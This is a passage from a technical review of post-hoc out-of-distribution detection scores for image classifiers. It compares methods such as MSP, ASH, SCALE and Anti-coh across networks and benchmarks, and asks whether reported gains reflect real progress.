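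Another approach is to learn from past results. *M3OOD* (2025) trains a model on how detectors performed on earlier, labelled pairs of datasets, then uses it to pick a detector for a new pair without needing OOD labels for it. For this to work, performance on the earlier pairs has to predict performance on the new one.

### Tuning on held-out classes

Choosing a score often leaves its settings to be tuned. Mondal and colleagues tune them by using some of the training classes as stand-ins for OOD data:

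1. Remove a random set of classes and train the same architecture on the rest.
2. Treat the removed classes as OOD for this new network.
3. Repeat with other random sets, and find the settings that give the best average AUROC.
4. Use those settings on the original network, which was trained on all the classes.

They tried removing different numbers of classes and chose between those numbers using fresh samples of images. For CIFAR-10, they removed one to five of the ten classes, with ten random selections for each number, which required 50 extra networks.

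They compared tuning on held-out classes with tuning on random noise and on adversarial images. Held-out classes had the clearest advantage for detectors with several settings. PLF, which reshapes the features with a piecewise linear function, has seven. With held-out classes, PLF had the best AUROC on 10 of 12 CIFAR tests and all five ImageNet-200 tests. On ImageNet-1K, it was best on four of five tests with a MobileNetV2 and on three of five with a ResNet-50, although they write in the text that it was best on all five with the ResNet-50.

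Tuning on a poor stand-in for out-of-distribution data can make a detector perform much worse. With a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100, PLF's AUROC on MNIST was 51.75%, close to chance, after tuning on noise and 78.71% after tuning on held-out classes. Results were mixed for detectors with one setting. Adversarial images were better for ASH on all five ImageNet-200 tests, and held-out classes improved KNN on CIFAR-10 by less than 0.1 points.

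We can also compare held-out classes with the real OOD images that OpenOOD uses for tuning. The table gives near-OOD and far-OOD results for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet.

| AUROC, near / far | Tuned on OOD images | Tuned on held-out classes |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 77.38% / 93.67% | 77.44% / 92.64% |
| ASH | 78.17% / 95.74% | 78.22% / 95.26% |
| KNN | 71.10% / 90.18% | 71.48% / 89.93% |
| VRA | 77.75% / 94.89% | 75.29% / 91.85% |
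| PLF | 76.82% / 95.27% | 78.08% / 91.90% |

ReAct, ASH and KNN lose about a point or less. VRA and PLF, which have the most settings, lose more than 3 points on far-OOD, so they still benefit from real OOD images. Held-out classes come from the same collection as the familiar ones, which makes them near-OOD. That would explain why PLF improves on near-OOD but gets worse on far-OOD, though VRA gets worse on both.

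The procedure is demanding because the user must train many networks and needs the full training set. Mondal and colleagues tested it only on convolutional networks. It could in principle choose between scores as well as tune them, but they didn't test this. The retrained networks would also differ from the original in their random seed, which can itself change the ranking.

### Combining scores as a hedge

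A user who can't identify the best score could combine several. Suppose two scores each have an SD of 1 and average 1 point higher on ID inputs than on OOD ones. If both are normally distributed, each has an AUROC of 76%. If their errors are also independent, their sum has an AUROC of 84%. But if one of them instead averages 1 point lower on ID inputs, the sum has an AUROC of 50%.

*Multi-Method Ensemble for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Rakotoarivony, 2025) multiplies several scores together, including SCALE, ViM and a distance to class means. It also rewards agreement between the largest logit and the nearest class mean. With a ViT, the two agreed on the class for 90% of ImageNet images but only 43% of iNaturalist images.

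The combination worked well as a hedge on ImageNet. At least nine different methods reached the top three for some pairing of network and OOD dataset, while the combination was consistently among the top three. With BiT, its average FPR95 was 27.57%, about 6 points lower than the best single method's.

The paper's proof that combining scores helps is weaker than these results. It shows that the product has at least as large a gap between average ID and OOD scores as any of its components. The proof assumes that every component scores ID images higher on average, and that the scores vary together at least as strongly on ID images as on OOD images. But a larger gap doesn't guarantee a better AUROC, because doubling every score doubles the gap without changing the ranking.

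That last assumption can fail badly in a new domain. In *SABRE*, Wisell and Sekeh (2026) tested nine scores with CLIP on ordinary photographs and on microscope images of bowel tissue. The energy score's AUROC fell from 98.5% on iNaturalist to 43.6% on one tissue dataset, and MSP's fell from 87.9% to 29.9%. The Mahalanobis distance still reached 79.6%.

On that tissue dataset, they compared several ways of combining the scores:

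| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Plain average of all nine | 68.6% |
| Weighted average of all nine | 78.7% |
| SABRE, up to three scores per image | 76.3% |
| Random selection with the same weights | 76.6% |
| Best single score | 79.9% |

The weights come from each score's AUROC on a small labelled sample from the new domain. A score with an AUROC of 80% gets a weight of 0.6, and one at or below 50% gets zero. SABRE uses language models to decide which scores to run, but choosing at random worked just as well, so the benefit came from the weights. Fifty labelled examples were enough, but some of them had to be OOD. Without OOD examples, a user can't know which scores have reversed, and the unweighted average of the scores was 11 points worse than the best single score.

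*TriScore* uses only ID data for calibration. It adds two measurements to the energy score: how easily a small change to the image alters the prediction, and how consistent the prediction is when the image is transformed. Across four ImageNet networks, it had a higher average AUROC on adversarial images than 15 other post-hoc methods. The paper describes it only as competitive on standard OOD benchmarks.

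### What theory rules out

Fang, Li and colleagues ask when ID data alone can be enough. Their 2024 paper, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, extends a 2022 version, *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* They start with a set of possible ID-OOD distribution pairs and a set of allowed scoring functions. Detection is learnable if some algorithm, trained only on ID data, gets ever closer to the best AUROC that any allowed function could achieve. It must do so for every pair in the set, with the same bound on its average shortfall.

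If the set contains every possible pair, including those where ID and OOD inputs overlap, detection is not learnable. In Li and colleagues' example, ID inputs are centred at 0 and OOD inputs at either 2 or −2, and the two cases require opposite rankings. The training data are the same in both cases, so a detector cannot learn which ranking to use from them, however many there are. Ranking by distance from 0 is a reasonable compromise, but it is not the best choice in either case.

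Fang and colleagues prove that when in-distribution and out-of-distribution data do not overlap, detection is learnable for fully connected networks if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but there are about 10^7398 possible colour images of CIFAR's size, so a guarantee that holds with unlimited training data may not apply to a training set of 50,000 images.

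The theory also has positive results for narrower sets of distributions. One gives a necessary and sufficient condition for learnability when there are finitely many possible ID distributions. Fang and colleagues interpret their results as support for detection when OOD images clearly differ from ID images in both content and style. They also conclude that nobody should expect one algorithm to work everywhere.

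Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, consider such theory too pessimistic, since detection works reasonably well in practice. When they relax the requirement that the same amount of data be enough in every case, several of the negative results become positive. This helps when training data is scarce, but it can't help in the example with centres at 2 and −2, where the missing information is about the OOD inputs.

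The impossibility results show that no method can always find the best score from ID data alone, but one might still usually choose a good score for the kinds of images a particular system receives. The ResNet-18 results are evidence of this, but only for closely related networks.

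## Has the field made steady progress?

Nearly every paper that proposes a post-hoc score reports that it beats earlier ones, and the best published results on OpenOOD's ImageNet benchmark have kept rising. Papers often use different test data, but Zhang and colleagues ran the older methods under one protocol, so we can compare those methods in order of publication. Zöngür and colleagues extend the ImageNet results to 2025 with the same ResNet-50 and test sets.

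| Year | AUROC | ImageNet-1K, far-OOD | ImageNet-1K, near-OOD | CIFAR-10, near-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | MSP | 85.23% | 76.02% | 88.03% |
| 2020 | Energy | 89.47% | 75.89% | 87.58% |
| 2021 | ReAct | 93.67% | 77.38% | 87.11% |
| 2023 | ASH | 95.74% | 78.17% | 75.27% |
| 2024 | SCALE | 96.53% | 81.36% | – |
| 2025 | ActSub with SCALE | 96.96% | 84.24% | – |

The far-OOD results support the claim of steady progress, since AUROC rose with every new method, by 10.5 points in total from MSP to ASH. Near-OOD AUROC rose by only about two points in the six years to 2023, then by another six in the next two years. Part of that six-point rise comes from a change of ASH variant, since Zöngür and colleagues list ASH-S at 79.63%. On CIFAR-10, each newer method did worse than the one before it, and ASH scored almost 13 points below MSP.

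This series flatters the field because it includes only methods that did well on ImageNet. Of the post-hoc methods published from 2018 to 2023, Zhang and colleagues tested 16 on all four of their benchmarks, and many of these did not beat MSP:

| Methods that beat MSP, out of 16 | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3 | 5 |
| CIFAR-100 | 3 | 9 |
| ImageNet-200 | 0 | 8 |
| ImageNet-1K | 5 | 12 |

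On ImageNet-1K, even a 2017 method reaches 77.14% on near-OOD images, only a point below ASH. The method adds temperature scaling to MSP, with the temperature chosen to make confidence match accuracy.

Scores did not rise further in the latest comparable result. Anti-coh, a modified version of SCALE that Kim and colleagues proposed in October 2026, averages 90.65% over the five ImageNet test sets with a ResNet-50, below ActSub's 2025 average of 91.87% over the same sets. The Anti-coh paper does not include ActSub in its comparison, but the two papers' test setups seem to differ little, since SCALE averages 90.24% in one and 90.46% in the other.

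The papers disagree more about AdaSCALE. Regmi found that both of its variants outperformed SCALE on a ResNet-50, while Kim and colleagues found that both did worse than SCALE, averaging 88.85% and 89.81%.

Four explanations could account for a rising series of results like the one on ImageNet, and more than one can be true. The scoring functions may have become better in general, or only on one network and one group of test sets. Researchers may have picked lucky results from many noisy ones. Or better networks may have produced gains that researchers credited to the scoring function.

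### General progress, or progress on one network?

Kim and colleagues tested old and new scores on ten ImageNet networks. Three of them, ResNet-50, ResNet-101 and MobileNetV2, have only non-negative features. The table gives AUROC averaged over the five test sets.

| Year | Score | ResNet-50 | Average of ten networks | Networks where it beats MSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | MSP | 81.21% | 80.97% | – |
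| 2018 | Mahalanobis | 66.58% | 79.83% | 7 |
| 2020 | Energy | 83.71% | 73.91% | 3 |
| 2021 | ReAct | 86.92% | 82.05% | 6 |
| 2022 | KNN | 81.69% | 83.77% | 9 |
| 2023 | ASH-S | 89.53% | 47.85% | 3 |
| 2023 | NNGuide | 86.50% | 85.42% | 9 |
| 2024 | SCALE | 90.24% | 71.28% | 3 |
| 2024 | OptFS | 87.64% | 84.74% | 10 |
| 2025 | CADRef | 89.43% | 87.12% | 9 |
| 2026 | Anti-coh | 90.65% | 85.81% | 10 |

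(CADRef splits the features into two groups by the sign of their contribution to the top logit. It then measures how far each group lies from the class averages in the training data.)

The field has made some general progress. The best ten-network average rose by about six points between 2017 and 2025, and several newer scores beat MSP on nine or ten networks. But most of this progress came from different papers than the ResNet-50 records did. The ResNet-50 record passed from MSP to energy, then ReAct, ASH-S, SCALE and Anti-coh. The record for the ten-network average passed from MSP to ReAct, then KNN, NNGuide and CADRef. KNN, NNGuide and CADRef all compare an image's features with training data, while the later ResNet-50 records were set by activation shaping methods.

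Shaping works on more than one network, though. In Regmi's tests, SCALE beat MSP on both near-OOD and far-OOD images with five convolutional networks (two ResNets, a RegNet, a ResNeXt and a DenseNet), but lost on both with an EfficientNetV2, a ViT and a Swin transformer. On far-OOD images, its AUROC was 95.05% against MSP's 83.81% with the ResNet-101, but 62.58% against 87.92% with the EfficientNetV2. Even within the family of networks that benefit from shaping, a newer training recipe can greatly reduce the gains.

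An average over networks also depends on which networks are included. SCALE works on five convolutional networks among Regmi's eight, and its average over all eight is within about a point of MSP's on both near-OOD and far-OOD images. In the ten-network test, SCALE works on only three networks, and its average is almost ten points behind MSP's.

All of these networks classify ImageNet images, and a method's rank on ImageNet is a poor predictor of its rank on CIFAR-10. In Zhang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, KNN (2022) is the best post-hoc method on near-OOD images, beating MSP by 2.6 points. Anti-coh beats MSP by 2.2 points in its own paper's CIFAR-10 test, but does worse than several older scores on CIFAR-100. These results show no progress on CIFAR near-OOD detection since 2022.

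### Could selection explain the gains?

A method tuned on OOD images may score well because it has learned to recognise particular datasets. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset identity, not novelty*, measured this effect on 11 ImageNet networks and six CIFAR-100 architectures. They fitted a detector on half the images of an OOD dataset and tested it on the other half. Then they fitted it on the other OOD datasets and tested it on the same held-out half. The drop in AUROC between the two tests shows how much of the first result depended on having seen that dataset.

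They applied this to detectors with different amounts of freedom. The simplest, VarRatio, uses no OOD images. It compares the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class with the variance of the squared distances to all classes.

| AUROC, dataset seen / held out | ImageNet | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| VarRatio, nothing fitted | 89.13% / 89.13% | 80.84% / 80.84% |
| One constant, tuned on the test dataset | 89.91% / 89.39% | 82.28% / 80.75% |
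| Linear combination of 13 measurements | 92.09% / 90.15% | 85.23% / 80.42% |
| Linear combination of all features | 98.91% / 91.65% | 94.51% / 74.70% |

On CIFAR-100, fitting all the features appears to raise AUROC by almost 14 points, but it lowers AUROC by 6 points on a dataset the detector has not seen.

Lee and Kang explain the drop geometrically. Let Δ be the displacement from the average ID features to the average features of one OOD dataset, and θ the angle between Δ and the average displacement of the other OOD datasets. If lengths and angles take the covariance of the features into account, holding out the dataset reduces the separation between ID and OOD scores by

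‖Δ‖ (1 − cos θ)

If every OOD dataset lay in the same direction, θ would be zero and the detector would lose nothing. A linear combination of all the features can use a direction that suits only one dataset. The 13 measurements don't indicate which class an image is near, so the OOD datasets are more alike in these measurements.

This kind of overfitting probably doesn't explain the ImageNet series. ReAct, ASH and SCALE each have one main setting, and OpenOOD tunes it on separate validation images. When Lee and Kang tuned their single constant that way, holding out the test dataset changed the average AUROC by at most 0.02 points. This evidence is indirect because they tested a constant in a distance score rather than a shaping percentile, and it doesn't cover older papers that tuned on their test images.

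Selection between methods is harder to rule out. Zhang and colleagues charted the test data used in more than 100 papers and found no consistent pattern, so researchers could choose datasets that suited their method. A shared benchmark removes that freedom but creates another problem, because everyone develops methods for the same images and often the same downloaded network. With the same 0.5-point noise as in the earlier tuning example, the top scorer among 16 equally good methods would look about 0.9 points better than it is. This gap is almost as large as ASH's near-OOD lead over temperature scaling, but far smaller than ASH's 10.5-point lead over MSP on far-OOD images or ActSub's 8.2-point lead on near-OOD images.

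### How much credit belongs to the network?

The ImageNet series uses the same trained ResNet-50 throughout, so better features can't explain its rise. They do matter when a paper changes the network as well as the score. Zhang and colleagues tested MSP and ASH on the standard ResNet-50 and on one trained with AugMix, which blends several altered copies of each training image:

| Near-OOD AUROC, ImageNet-1K | Standard training | AugMix |
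|---|---|---|
| MSP | 76.02% | 77.49% |
| ASH | 78.17% | 82.16% |

Changing only the score from MSP to ASH adds 2.15 points, and changing only the network from the standard one to one trained with AugMix adds 1.47. Changing both adds 6.14, which is 2.52 more than the sum of the separate gains, so the improvement can't be attributed entirely to either the score or the network. When ASH is already in use, AugMix adds 3.99 points, more than ASH adds on the standard network.

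A different augmentation can have the opposite effect. On ImageNet-200, training with RegMixup raised MSP's near-OOD AUROC from 83.34% to 84.13% but lowered ASH's from 82.38% to 79.38%. In a paper that tested only that network, MSP would lead ASH by almost five points instead of about one.

Some papers introduce both a score and a training method. The SCALE paper, for example, also proposed ISH, which gives more weight during training to images with clear in-distribution features. In Regmi's tests with a ResNet-50, ISH raised SCALE's near-OOD AUROC from 74.20% to 76.41%. A "SCALE" result obtained with ISH therefore includes improvements from both the score and the training method.

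On CIFAR-10, changes to training have improved detection more than new scores have. LogitNorm, which normalises the logits during training, reaches 92.33% on near-OOD images and 96.74% on far-OOD images. The best post-hoc results with ordinary training are 90.64% and 93.48%. On ImageNet-1K, however, Zhang and colleagues tested training methods that use no outlier images, and none beat ASH. The fourth explanation therefore fits CIFAR-10 better than ImageNet.

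### What have the newer scores achieved?

The improvement is large for the standard ResNet-50. Far-OOD FPR95 falls from 51.47% with MSP to 16.53% with SCALE and 14.29% with ActSub. Krumpl and colleagues point out that ResNet-50s remain practical where larger models are too expensive. They also say that the top-ranked methods on established benchmarks usually remain reliable for networks trained in the standard way.

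SCALE's success also extends beyond one recipe, since it had the best average rank across their 56 ResNet-50s. But its results varied a lot between recipes, so a good average rank doesn't guarantee a good result on a particular network.

Researchers also understand the failures better, which has led to some fixes. For example, negative features can cancel positive ones in SCALE's scaling factor, so Kim and colleagues take absolute values before computing its two sums.

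The fix gives the right order in the toy network's earlier example with negative features, where the familiar input was (3, 2.5, −2.5, −2) and the unfamiliar one was (2, 1.5, −0.5, −0.5). With absolute values, the ratio of the two sums is 10/5.5 for the familiar input and 4.5/3.5 for the unfamiliar one, so the factors are 6.16 and 3.62 instead of 1.20 and 2.04. The leading logit is then 33.9 for the familiar input and 12.7 for the unfamiliar one, so the familiar input has the larger logit, as it should.

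On real networks, the fix raised SCALE's average AUROC from 68.31% to 81.59% on a ViT-B/16 and from 51.24% to 81.05% on a SwinV2-B. These scores are close to MSP's 80.62% and 81.75%. Anti-coh, which also reduces the scaling factor when many features count against the predicted class, reaches 82.92% and 85.06%.

Anti-coh makes shaping usable on networks with negative features, but the Mahalanobis distance, from 2018, still has a higher AUROC on all seven of them, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge.

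### Similar audits in other fields

Researchers in other parts of computer science have also checked whether years of reported gains amounted to real progress. In *A Metric Learning Reality Check*, Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2020) studied methods that train networks to place similar images close together. Earlier papers had often compared methods on different networks or used test data to guide training. When Musgrave and colleagues retrained the methods under equal conditions, the newer ones were only marginally better than much older ones.

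Some OOD detection papers made the same mistakes, such as tuning ODIN on images from the test sets. But the main ImageNet gains remained when Zhang and colleagues gave every post-hoc method the same network and validation images. ASH still beat MSP by more than ten points on far-OOD images.

*Improvements That Don't Add Up* (Armstrong, Moffat and colleagues, 2009) examined about a decade of papers on document search. Dozens reported improvements, but there was little evidence that search had improved overall. Many of the papers had compared their methods with weak baselines, often worse than the median system in the original competitions.

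OOD detection has had similar problems with baselines. The VRA paper compared its method with the weakest variant of ASH, and the Anti-coh paper left out ActSub. The overall trend differs, however, because results on the standard ImageNet benchmark have clearly risen.

In *Are We Really Making Much Progress?*, Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019) examined 18 neural methods for recommender systems from leading conferences and could reproduce only seven with reasonable effort. Simpler methods, such as nearest neighbours, often beat six of those seven.

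A close parallel is that none of the 16 methods counted above beat MSP on ImageNet-200 near-OOD. Results seem more reproducible in OOD detection, at least for well-known scores. Guglielmo and Masana's average for SCALE on the ResNet-50 is 90.42%, within 0.2 points of the averages in the other two papers. Results for AdaSCALE conflict, so this agreement doesn't extend to every method.

All three audits found that much of the advantage of newer methods disappeared in a fair comparison. OOD detection differs in a more basic way, because a newer score can have a large advantage in one fair comparison and a large disadvantage in another when the network or the test data changes. Researchers would not discover this through stronger baselines and careful tuning if they all still used one network.

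### Do the benchmarks measure what safety researchers asked for?

Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021) listed anomaly detection as a research priority in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*. They wanted detectors that could warn operators about new hazards or trigger a cautious fallback. They noted that detectors for large images still could not reliably recognise random noise as anomalous. They also asked for work on changes in the environment over time and on practical settings such as computer intrusion, malware and biosafety. Finally, they wanted tools to help find an anomaly's origin and decide whether it is dangerous or merely a nuisance.

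The standard benchmarks measure only a small part of this. OpenOOD's ImageNet test sets contain photographs and textures, but no noise or plain-colour images. Bitterwolf and colleagues' synthetic tests cover some of these missing cases. The full-spectrum setting includes changes in style and image quality, but treats them as variations a detector should accept. It doesn't test whether a system can detect gradual changes in its environment.

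AUROC and FPR95 give every OOD image in a test set equal weight, so a detector that misses a dangerous object can get the same result as one that misses a harmless pattern. Neither metric measures whether a detector can locate or explain what is unusual.

Zhang and colleagues plan to extend OpenOOD to object detection, image segmentation and language. They also warn that adversarial attacks can easily defeat existing detectors, which matters for detecting intrusions and malware because attackers will try to look normal. A higher AUROC on the current test sets isn't evidence of progress against such attacks.

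### How could papers make progress visible?

Krumpl and colleagues call for tests on many models with a wide range of training recipes. Such tests take fairly little compute for post-hoc scores, because they can use networks that somebody else has already trained. The networks should also cover several architectures, including some with negative features. Papers should report results for each network as well as the average, since the average depends on which networks are included.

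Anti-coh improves on SCALE by only 0.41 points on the ResNet-50 but by almost 20 on a Swin-B, so someone who looked only at the ResNet-50 results would miss its main contribution.

Papers should also compare a new score with the best older scores of every kind. Anti-coh has the highest AUROC on six of the ten networks among the output and shaping scores in its paper's main comparison. When the feature-based scores in the appendix are included, it has the highest AUROC on three networks, all of which have only non-negative features.

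When a paper changes both the training and the score, a table with all four combinations of old and new training and scores, like the one for AugMix and ASH, would separate the two effects. Lee and Kang recommend holding out whole datasets when a detector uses OOD images to fit anything more complex than a single constant.

Armstrong and colleagues proposed regular comparisons, supported by a public database of results. OpenOOD's online leaderboard already does part of this. If its maintainers added a fixed group of networks and reran MSP and the leading older scores whenever the test sets changed, readers could compare a 2026 method directly with one from 2017. Some of the test sets should be new each time, so that researchers can't have designed their methods around them.
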